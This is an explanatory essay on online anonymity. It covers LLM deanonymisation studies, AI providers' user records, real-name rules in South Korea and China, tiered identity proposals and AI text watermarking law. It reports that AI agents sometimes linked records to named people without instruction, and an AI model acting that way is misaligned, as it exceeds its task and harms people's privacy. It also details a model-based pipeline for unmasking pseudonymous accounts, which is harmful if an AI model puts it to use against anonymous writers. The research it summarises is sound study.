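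Garrick doesn't mention the dots, but investigators may still have examined them, because an affidavit has to show only probable cause and Garrick notes that this one leaves things out. After the arrest, the security researcher Robert Graham decoded dots in the copy that The Intercept had published and found a serial number and a print date of May 9, the same day Garrick gives. The dots could have identified the printer and the minute of printing. Linking them to a person would have required the agency's own records, which had already narrowed the search to six people. At most, the dots might have helped distinguish among those six if they had used different printers or printed at different times.

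Winner pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months. Printer tracking dots matter more when the printer keeps no log, or when someone prints at home on a machine they bought by card. Digital files can carry similar traces in their metadata. For the hospital nurse, the greater danger is probably the access log that produced the list of 40 people, which even SecureDrop can't erase.

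### How ordinary facts narrow the search

A person who left no such log can still give themselves away by describing their life. Suppose an anonymous writer lives in a metropolitan area of a million people and mentions four facts over several months. The proportions here are invented:

| What the posts reveal | Share of the remaining people | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the area | | 1,000,000 |
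| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Works in intensive care | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Grew up speaking Polish | 1 in 25 | 40 |
| Has a child who started school this autumn | 1 in 10 | 4 |

None of these facts is secret or unusual, but together they describe about one person in 250,000. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and these facts supply about 18. The calculation assumes that each share holds among the people left at that step. If the intensive care unit had recruited heavily in Poland, for example, more than four people would remain.

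Latanya Sweeney estimated that a postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Forum users were safer in practice because someone had to read hundreds of posts, pick out the clues and search for people who matched. That work took enough effort that investigators mostly saved it for important targets.

### Deanonymisation by language models

Language models now do much of this work cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models could link pseudonymous accounts to people, or to other accounts of the same person. The results are given as *recall*, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, and *precision*, the share of the attacker's answers that are right. An attacker who answers only when very confident gains precision but loses recall.

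In the first experiment, the researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

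A second experiment ran in the opposite direction, starting from a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account. The researchers had 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to search. Their system worked in four steps:

1. A model summarised what each account's posts revealed about its owner.
2. The system converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used these to find the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
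3. A model picked the likeliest account from the 100, or none, and a stronger model compared the pair in detail.
4. The stronger model scored its confidence, and the system discarded matches below a chosen threshold.

At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Without the third step, in which models reason about the candidates, the newer method found only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from that step. This experiment is the closer parallel to the hospital's search, because managers would also start with a list of known people, and theirs has only 40 names.

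Matching was much less successful when people revealed less. The researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, reduced them to film reviews, and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third dataset, they split each user's Reddit history into two periods separated by a one-year gap, and matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

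The main weakness of the experiments is that they needed people whose identities the researchers could check. Users who link to their LinkedIn profile have made little effort to hide, and they were probably easier to find than a careful whistleblower, even after the researchers cleaned their posts. Splitting one account in two also produces halves that are more alike than two accounts someone deliberately keeps apart. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. However, they used models from around the end of 2025, and more reasoning improved the results at high precision, so current models would probably do better.

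Precision also depends on whether the right person is among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give this formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the share of searches in which a true match exists. Among those searches, T is the share in which the attacker finds the match, and F is the share in which the attacker names someone else. Among searches without a true match, A is the share in which the attacker names anyone.

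Suppose T is 45% and both F and A are 1%. If every search has a true match, precision is about 98%. If only one search in 100 has one, precision falls to 31%, and more than two-thirds of the people named are wrongly identified. An attacker can raise precision by naming someone only when the match is more certain. Even when only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the researchers could identify about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision. A cautious attacker would therefore miss most people but make few mistakes, though a hospital manager who only wants a suspect may be less cautious.

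Rewriting a post in a different style offers limited protection, because the method relies mainly on what people write about, not how they phrase it. Translating the nurse's post hides punctuation habits but keeps the ward, the shift and the date. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked records to named individuals without being instructed to.

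### AI providers as holders of evidence

The nurse's AI provider may still have both versions of the post, along with the details of the account used to request the translation. Someone who has only the published post could try to identify that account from the text.

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. The administrator of child abuse sites, while chatting with an undercover agent, described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government asked OpenAI for the account behind two specific prompts, and OpenAI handed over a spreadsheet of data.

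Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it concerned one suspect and the text was distinctive enough to make a mistake unlikely. She is more concerned about broader demands to identify everyone who entered a certain kind of prompt. Police have made similar demands of Google for everyone who searched for a given phrase. OpenAI's policy at the time required requests to identify the account unambiguously, but it was unclear how the company would apply that rule to a request containing only a prompt, or how well it could search all its users' chats for that prompt.

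Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI reports that 224 of the 309 sought data such as names, email addresses and payment records, and that it disclosed data in 146 of those cases. Another 75 sought the content of chats or files, and it disclosed data in 62. The totals exclude national security demands, which companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges, and don't show how many requests concerned anonymous speech. A subpoena can be enough to obtain a name, while the content of a chat generally requires a search warrant.

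Some services relay prompts to AI providers after removing the user's IP address and account details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise former customers by comparing new prompts with their old ones. The provider could match at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of coding assistant users, but that group had only about 30 people, and programmers often return to the same project, which may make them easier to match. For users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10%. Both figures assume the provider accepts mistaking up to 10% of strangers for known customers, which is too many for a reliable identification but might be enough to single someone out for investigation. Using software to rewrite the prompts made almost no difference.

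Identity checks can attach a legal name to these records. Anthropic's privacy policy for consumer accounts, in force since July 8, 2026, adds a category called "Verification Data", which covers images of government identity documents, photos or videos of the user, and facial geometry templates (measurements of a face that software can compare). Only some users face these checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people may be asked to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities or as part of safety checks, and the reasons include preventing abuse and meeting legal obligations.

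An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and shares it outside the verification process only where the law requires. The images stay off Anthropic's own systems, but they can still be obtained through a valid legal demand.

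ConductAtlas compared the new policy with the January version and also found changes to the wording on disclosure. The old text let Anthropic give data to regulators in response to their requests or to assist investigations. The new text refers to legal process and "enforceable" government requests, but also permits disclosure that Anthropic believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity. It isn't clear that this gives governments more access than before. For an anonymous writer, the more important change is that an account that once needed only an email address may now be linked to their passport and face.

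The nurse could avoid creating such a record by running a translation model on their own computer, though that takes more technical skill than using a chatbot.

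## What real-name rules achieved and cost

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required its busiest websites to link each post to its author's official identity. No other democracy has come as close to a national trial of whether people behave better online when they can be identified.

### South Korea's rule

Parliament passed the rule in January 2007, after several cases of anonymous posters exposing or attacking private individuals. A series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments added to the pressure (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

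According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 judgment, the rule at first applied to portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private.

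The check usually worked like this:

1. A user who wanted to post gave their name and resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen.
2. A credit-rating agency confirmed the user's identity for the site. Some checks used a mobile phone or credit card number as well.
3. The user posted, under a nickname if the site allowed it.
4. The site kept the identity record until six months after the post came down. If nobody deleted the post, it kept the record indefinitely.

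The "real-name" rule therefore let people post under a nickname, as long as the site held their real identity. Investigators could obtain that identity on request, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Portals also had to give a poster's name and address to people who wanted to sue the poster for libel or invasion of privacy, SecurityWeek reported.

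Someone with a stolen registration number could pass the check. Within weeks of the launch, more than nine million subscribers to Naver, the largest portal, had checked their usernames and erased 104,000 of them, possibly because of identity theft, according to The Korea Times' *Identity Theft Hits Portal Sites* (2007). An operator with enough stolen numbers could have registered 500 fake residents, while an honest nurse would have left a record of their real identity.

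### How much abuse declined

The best-known study of the rule's effects is Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). They collected about two million posts from a political discussion board on a large portal, where people wrote under nicknames. For comparison, they used a newspaper's forum that displayed real names regardless of the law. They counted the posts containing any of 34 common swear words.

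| Posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname board, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname board, same dates in 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

On the nickname board, swearing fell by about 28%, or roughly 15 posts per thousand. It had risen at the same time of year in 2006, so the season probably doesn't explain the fall. If swearing would otherwise have risen as it did in 2006, the rule's effect was closer to 22 posts per thousand. Swearing barely changed on the real-name forum, which fits the theory that the rule mattered only where people had felt anonymous.

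Over six months, the share on the nickname board fell further, from 5.58% to 3.26%. That comparison is less reliable because the number of posts more than doubled as a presidential election approached, and the newcomers may have sworn less.

It is also unclear whether individuals changed their behaviour. Of 199 users who had sworn in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% of a similar group in 2006. This measure would miss users who still swore, but less often. Even so, it suggests that some of the improvement came from a change in who was posting. As for lost speech, daily posts on the nickname board fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, while the number of participants hardly changed.

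Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing users had nothing new to do when the rule took effect. The study's results may therefore reflect how people reacted to a well-publicised reminder that the authorities could trace them, more than the effect of creating identity records.

Other studies found less improvement. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, compared one portal's boards over only the ten days before and the ten days after the change. Slander and swearing declined in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. The decline came from replies to posts that were themselves abusive, so the rule may have discouraged retaliation more than first attacks. People also wrote less and deleted more.

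The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective* reports that the regulator's own study classed 13.9% of posts as malicious in 2007 and found a drop of only 0.9 percentage points a year later. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cho and Kim, since people can be malicious without using any of the 34 listed words. But a policymaker who wants to protect people from harassment should probably care more about the regulator's broader measure.

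By the election campaign of April 2012, the government had announced that it would repeal the rule, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 political comments from that campaign on 26 sites. Swearing or name-calling was actually more common on sites that still verified users, appearing in 18.1% of comments, compared with 11.5% on the others.

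This is weak evidence that verification causes abuse. Only five of the 26 sites still verified users, and Cho and Kwon had to assume that the choice to do so was effectively random. People who wrote ten or more comments supplied 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% on the others, so the two groups of sites evidently had different audiences. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that verification was still making comments much more civil by then.

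Together, the Korean studies suggest that the rule modestly reduced crude language in the short term but did little to reduce malice more generally. None of them measured whether victims found it easier to identify and sue their attackers, which was the rule's other purpose.

### The breach and the judgment

In July 2011, hackers stole data about roughly 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications, AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encoded registration numbers and passwords, according to The Korea Times. The state generally didn't let users replace a stolen registration number as they could a password.

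Korean sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the rule was not the only reason the company held this data, but it made collecting them compulsory and stopped sites from deleting them. Within weeks of the breach, the government announced plans to scrap the system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). In February 2012, the regulator said sites would have to stop collecting registration numbers that August and destroy those they held within two years, according to The Next Web's *New regulations will forbid Korean websites from collecting IDs to verify users* (2012).

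The Constitutional Court struck the rule down on August 23, 2012, before the government had repealed it. All eight judges agreed. They accepted that preventing defamation was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it, but they held that the rule restricted speech far more than it needed to, for several reasons:

- Police could already trace most offenders through IP addresses, and sites could remove or block illegal posts.
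- The rule treated every citizen as a potential wrongdoer and exposed their records to leaks and misuse.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post at all.
- Users could move to foreign sites, so the rule put Korean companies at a disadvantage without stopping the abuse.
- The regulator's own research contained no evidence that defamatory posts had fallen significantly.

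One foreign site, YouTube, avoided the real-name rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Users could still upload by choosing a different country.

The court defended a limited form of anonymity. It objected to collecting everyone's identity in advance, partly because investigators could identify a particular speaker afterwards. A whistleblower whom the police could trace through an IP address would have been only partly protected. The court's argument has also weakened since 2012 wherever attackers route their traffic through other countries.

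South Korea has kept a narrower requirement that people verify their identity on message boards run by public institutions. The court upheld it by five votes to four in 2022, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A year earlier, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, the court had struck down a separate real-name rule for election periods.

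### Registration and location labels in China

China introduced a nationwide real-name policy for online accounts in June 2017, and research on its effects is mixed. Li and Hui studied 1.9 million posts on three forums and found that the policy briefly reduced the sharing of pirated material, but piracy then increased. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that adopted verification at different times, and finds that information became more reliable on the one that verified its users first. An investor who spreads a false rumour may have more to lose from being traced than someone who shares a film. Both results provide little evidence about political speech, which China also censors directly.

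A later Chinese policy made part of each user's identity public. On April 28, 2022, Weibo, the country's largest microblogging site, began using IP addresses to show the user's location beside every post and comment, giving the province for users in China and the country or region for those abroad. Officials presented such labels as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference.

For *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) used Weibo comments they were already collecting for another project when the platform began showing users' locations. Every five minutes, their software recorded the top 20 comments under new posts by 165 government and media accounts, capturing many before censors could delete them. Weibo announced the policy only 16 minutes before it took effect, so users had no time to adapt. For about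 12 hours, it also mistakenly showed locations on older comments, which let the researchers compare the same groups before and after the change.

Overseas users' comments on posts about international affairs rose briefly from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. The effect was much greater inside China, where users' comments on posts that mentioned a Chinese province fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, and a smaller share of the remaining comments were critical.

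Yang and Xu attribute this mainly to hostility between regions. They argue that people who feared the state would have been most cautious about their own province, where officials could most easily punish them, yet outsiders withdrew more. The immediate figures support this less clearly than they suggest, since comments from outside the province fell by 93% (from 6.10 to 0.42 per post) and those from inside it by 92% (from 1.85 to 0.15). The difference appeared later, when local users returned fairly quickly and outsiders stayed away.

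The replies contain more direct evidence of hostility. Insults about people's home regions increased sharply, almost entirely between users from different provinces. In one exchange, a user from Fujian commented on population decline in the northeast and mentioned its supposed mafia, and others answered with remarks about Fujian's fraudsters. Readers couldn't have seen the first user's location before April 28.

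The study covers only three weeks of comments on official accounts, so it can't show whether people took their criticism elsewhere, though some probably did. In research described in University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism*, Ping Xu, Sirui Li and Yue Guo analyzed more than 160,000 Weibo comments. Negative comments became less common under government accounts but more common under others.

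Even a correct location label can mislead. Global Voices' *China* (2022) describes a video blogger who said she lived in the United States but whose posts were labeled as coming from Xiamen, a Chinese city. She explained that her sister published them for her, but few readers believed her.

X, formerly Twitter, introduced country labels in November 2025. Users soon found several popular accounts that posed as American voices in US politics but were apparently based on other continents. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged that some labels were wrong, and the company withdrew a separate field showing where each account was created because it was unreliable for older accounts. A virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic through another computer, can also make an account appear to be in the wrong country.

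X's country labels are less precise than Weibo's province labels, and they usually leave a user hidden among many other people. They can still harm an exile by revealing the country they fled to, if they had kept it secret. They also don't stop an operator from posing as 500 different residents of the country the operator is in, since an account's location doesn't show how many people are behind a set of accounts.

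### Names and stable pseudonyms

The Korean and Chinese rules both assumed that people behave better when they are easier to identify. Research on comment sections suggests that a lasting reputation may matter more. Someone who has spent years building a reputation under one pseudonym has more reason to protect it than someone who can discard a nickname after every argument, even if nobody knows either person's real name.

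Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, studied 45 million comments on the Huffington Post, an American news site that changed its rules twice between January 2013 and May 2015. At first, users could easily create and abandon pseudonyms. From December 2013 they had to authenticate their accounts, and in June 2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook, where most people use their real names. The researchers measured the cognitive complexity of each comment's wording, a rough sign of how carefully the writer reasoned. It rose after the site required authentication, then fell after the move to Facebook.

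This is good evidence against the idea that real names automatically produce the best discussion. It is weaker evidence that stable pseudonyms caused the improvement, because the site had no comparison group and each change may have attracted different people. Moving to Facebook changed the design of the comment section as well as the names in it. Complex wording also doesn't show that comments were civil or true.

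In the middle period, which conference notes on snurb.info describe as one of Facebook authentication, commenters could be pseudonymous to readers while Facebook held accounts that might identify them. The pseudonym might have helped a whistleblower, but a subpoena to Facebook could still have revealed who they were.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined about 530,000 comments on a German petition site where people could choose whether to show their names. Commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. The researchers argue this is because people who attack a politician or company over a perceived wrong often believe they are defending a social norm, and they want others to see them do it.

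Cho and Kwon found the opposite in South Korea. Commenters who logged in through a social network, which let readers visit their profiles, used abusive language in 10.7% of comments, compared with 17.0% for those who used other accounts. The setting may explain the difference, since a petition attracts people who already share a grievance. Together, the studies show that a visible name doesn't reliably curb abuse, but because people in both chose how visible to be, neither shows how they would behave if the law required real names.

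### Identity checks that grow with reach

Some current proposals would apply identity checks only to influential accounts. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, want governments to require three tiers:

| Tier | Typical accounts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal diaries, hobby groups | Ordinary site rules, with no link to a legal identity |
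| 2 | Niche influencers, local news pages | The platform privately checks a government identity, delays posts briefly and keeps an audit log |
| 3 | National media brands, celebrities | Independent fact-checkers review certain posts before the platform promotes them, and the public can search an archive of corrections |

Each platform would calculate a reach score from signals such as followers, shares and views. A single post that crossed a threshold would move the whole account into a higher tier. The proposal leaves the exact formula and thresholds for later work.

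Khachaturov and colleagues argue that the law protects all anonymous speakers equally while recommendation systems distribute attention very unequally. AI has made convincing fakes easy to make, and a fake can reach millions of people before a court has considered who made it. A platform that already held the creator's identity could respond quickly to a valid order. They also expect the delays and checks to make people think before posting.

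They present the scheme as an alternative to South Korea's blanket rule, which they say did not measurably reduce harm. That overlooks the fall in swearing that Cho and Kim found. The proposed second tier works much like the Korean rule, since the platform verifies a person privately and lets them keep a public pseudonym. The duty to verify would depend on an account's audience, rather than a website's as in South Korea.

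Their main evidence that the idea is workable comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators tend to add stricter entry conditions as communities grow. Small communities may ask newcomers for 50 karma, a score based on other users' votes, and large ones for more than 1,000. This supports matching safeguards to scale, but offers little support for checking government identities. Karma belongs to a pseudonym, and the conditions depend on the size of the community rather than the newcomer's own following. Moderators sometimes ask for proof of identity, as in interview forums where guests claim to be a particular person.

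The scheme would also work awkwardly for the two hypothetical users. The operator could keep each of the 500 accounts small enough for the first tier, even if together they dominated the town's forum. The nurse might have few followers, but if the post about falsified records spread widely, the forum would have to ask for government identification just as the hospital's lawyers began trying to find out who the nurse was.

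In *Shielded Speech*, the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry group, objects to SB 1228, a California bill that would require large platforms to seek to verify "highly influential" users. The group asks what would happen to a dissident from Russia or China who writes under a pseudonym and attracts a large audience. Such a person needs both influence and anonymity, and a rule based on reach would remove some of that anonymity when they had most to lose. The group also warns that platforms would keep the identity data to prove they had complied. It has a commercial interest in opposing the checks because its members would have to pay for them, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

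Khachaturov and colleagues note that some Chinese users closed their accounts for fear of surveillance when China required real-name registration for self-published media accounts with more than 500,000 followers. To address this fear, they propose keeping identities private and protecting them with safeguards including encryption, access logs, limits on how long platforms keep the data, and a judge's approval before disclosure.

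Those measures would help a dissident who mainly fears hostile readers or lives where courts are independent. They are much less useful against a government that controls its judges. They also depend on everyone with access to the data following the rules, which Twitter's staff may not have done in the case of the Saudi satirist Abdulrahman al-Sadhan. Encryption protects the record from a thief without the key, but the platform must be able to decrypt it to answer a court order, and an employee or a government may be able to exploit that ability for other reasons. The dissident could avoid the check by keeping their audience below the threshold, but would then lose the influence that made speaking worthwhile.

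## Watermarks and labels on AI output

Some rules require AI companies to put watermarks or other hidden marks in their models' output, as an alternative to checking who is speaking. Since August 2026, European Union law has required such marks in text, images, audio and video. A mark is a greater risk to an anonymous writer if it identifies the account that used the model, not just the model itself, and readers can't tell which it does by looking at the text.

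### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and "word" is close enough here. At each step the model calculates how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next, and usually several would do. A watermark makes use of that freedom. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a scheme that became a standard reference for later research:

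1. Before each new word, the software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary. These are the favoured words.
2. It raises the scores of the favoured words slightly, and the model then chooses as usual. If only one word makes sense, the model will probably still pick it.
3. The software repeats this for every word, with a new list each time.
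4. Later, a detector that holds the key reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured words in a passage. It doesn't need the model.

Unmarked text should contain favoured words only as often as chance would put them there. The detector measures the excess with a z-score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of words in the passage, G is the number of favoured words, and g is the share of favoured words expected by chance. Suppose the passage has 200 words and each list covers a quarter of the vocabulary. A person writing without the model would use about 50 favoured words, give or take six. If the detector counts 90, then z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.5. If each word were an independent draw, about one in 1.5 billion unmarked passages would score that high.

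Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4 and estimated that unmarked text would exceed it about three times in 100,000. At that rate, a forum that scanned a million human posts would flag about 30 of them. The true number could be higher, because people repeat phrases and their words are not independent draws.

The score depends heavily on length. A 50-word comment with the same share of favoured words scores only 3.3, but four such comments scored together reach 6.5 again. A site with access to a detector could therefore learn more about an account than about any single post, whether the account belongs to the nurse or to one of the operator's fake residents.

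The watermarking scheme has fewer choices to use when the wording is nearly fixed. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* gives the example of computer code, where rigid syntax leaves few interchangeable choices. A translation probably falls between code and free composition, since the original determines the meaning but leaves some choice of words.

Google published the method behind its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in the journal *Nature* in 2024. The method chooses each word by comparing candidates in a series of rounds, and a key helps decide which candidates win. Current products may work differently. Google tested the method on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no sign that users liked the watermarked ones less.

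Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models but hasn't published its method, and United Nations University calls its own account of how the mark works informed speculation. That account fits a detail in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which says that for some older models the mark becomes unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words.

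In 2024, OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark text after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said watermarking would make them use it less, according to Search Engine Journal. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that OpenAI's more recent marking has focused on images and audio.

### Marking the model or marking the user

A mark that shows only that a Claude model produced a text leaves the writer anonymous among everyone who uses Claude. But a watermark can carry more information, and each additional bit doubles the number of users it can tell apart. A service with 1.2 billion users would need 31 bits to give each one a unique number, since 30 bits allow about 1.07 billion combinations and 31 allow about 2.15 billion.

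The simplest way to build a multi-user watermark is to give each account its own key. The detector tries every key and reports the accounts with high scores. The more keys it tries, the more likely it is to find a false match. In the 200-word example, a wrong key would produce 90 favoured words about once in 1.5 billion tries, so a detector that tried 1.2 billion keys would report, on average, about 0.8 wrong accounts along with the right one.

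That narrows 1.2 billion people to about two, which falls short of proof. With 300 words and the same share of favoured words, the chance of any false match drops to about one in 20,000.

Researchers have found more efficient designs. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Wenjie Qu and colleagues spread a number across a passage with an error-correcting code, which can recover the number even if some of the signal is wrong. They correctly read a 20-bit number, enough to distinguish about a million users, from 97.6% of 200-token passages. Aloni Cohen, Alexis Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach designed multi-user watermarks that can trace text to one user, or to members of a group who combine their outputs to confuse the detector.

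A watermark that encoded a user number could have legitimate uses, such as showing that comments from 500 supposed residents all came from one account at an AI company. It could also harm people without revealing their names, because anyone able to read it could link a person's pseudonyms on different sites. Anthropic's description of its watermark neither mentions user numbers nor rules them out.

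A provider that keeps copies of its output can search them for a published passage and find the account that produced it, even if the text contains no identifying number.

Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this kind of search for detecting AI text in 2023. They stored 15 million model outputs and reworded some with paraphrasing software. The search still correctly matched 80% to 97% of the reworded passages, and wrongly matched about 1% of human-written ones. That error rate is far too high for naming a suspect among millions of people. But if a writer posts a model's output unchanged, the provider can search for an exact match.

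In the ChatGPT warrant case, investigators knew which company to ask because the suspect had named it. Without such a clue, a watermark could point them to the provider. How long a provider keeps chats may therefore matter more to an anonymous writer than what its watermark contains.

### What the rules allow a mark to contain

Four sets of rules on hidden marks differ in what they cover and what they require:

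| Rules | Output covered | What the hidden mark holds | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Text, images, audio, video | That AI generated or altered the content | In principle anyone who sees the content |
| California | Images, audio, video | Provider, system version, date and time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | The public, through a free tool |
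| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Type of content, provider's name or code, content number | Platforms, which must look for it in files |
| India | Audio and visual content | Where feasible, a unique identifier that points to the platform's system | The rules set no method for checking it |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says the duty focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content". It also says providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and should delete any other personal data once detection ends.

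That nearly rules out user numbers, at least as a way to comply with this article. But guidelines have less legal force than the Act. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, and the guidelines apply only once they are adopted.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. According to wording quoted by IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, the code requires companies to sign and time-stamp metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file. It encourages them to add further detail "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, the code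 recommends keeping it separate from the AI mark.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, objected that the metadata section of an earlier draft didn't address privacy. It argued that data protection law alone was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The final wording partly answers that objection, but it still relies on data protection law for the hardest cases.

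The final code also lets providers keep logs or fingerprints of their output to compare with a passage later. The first draft would have required this "where necessary", according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. Such a registry could work without account names, but a company that also keeps ordinary chat records could still use timestamps to link its entries to accounts.

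Detection must generally be free, and the code bars detectors from keeping what people submit, PPC Land reports. Regulators, police, media, researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits. By February 2, 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's in turn. This will help fact-checkers, as well as investigators who want to know which provider to send a legal demand to.

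The code is more lenient on short texts. The law firm Freshfields reads it as exempting text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, from watermarking, while another firm, Gleiss Lutz, reads it as requiring a watermark but accepting a less reliable one. Under either reading, the operator of the 500 fake residents can avoid reliable watermarking by keeping their comments short, while the nurse's detailed report gets a full watermark.

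A separate duty requires organisations and professionals who use AI to write or alter text about matters of public interest to disclose this with a visible label, unless a human reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Those who rely on this exemption must identify the responsible person in their records, according to Freshfields. An exile news site that hides its editors' names might find it safer to label its text than to use the exemption.

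The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally divided information about a file's origin into two types. "System provenance data" described the tool that made the file and could not reasonably be linked to a particular user. "Personal provenance data" included personal information and any device or service details that could be linked to a particular user. Each large provider had to offer a free detection tool that showed system data and withheld personal data.

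The state changed this in Senate Bill 1000, which became law and took effect on September 30, 2026. The bill removes the term "personal provenance data", according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the tool must now withhold "personal information" unless the user is warned that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation and then expressly agrees to include it. California's privacy law defines personal information broadly, so the change may make little difference.

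A larger gap remains, because the restriction applies only to what the tool displays. The hidden mark must still contain a unique identifier and the time of creation, and these provisions don't stop a provider from recording which account received which identifier. An image can therefore be anonymous to the public but traceable by anyone who can compel the provider to open its records. The law does protect people who check files, since providers may not retain personal information collected from them, or from the files they submit, beyond what compliance strictly requires.

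More duties begin on January 1, 2027. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for origin data in files, show users any information it contains about the system that made the file, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must have new devices embed a mark by default, so photographs that involve no AI will carry marks too.

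China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require both visible and hidden labels, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms check files for hidden labels and tell readers that content is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated. They then add their own name or code and another content number to the file. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains that a mandatory national standard sets the format.

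The rules, which the police help enforce, don't require the content number to identify a user. But Chinese platforms must already know who their users are, so a number that leads to an account will usually lead to a person.

A provider may supply output without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A user who asks for unlabelled output therefore leaves a record of the request.

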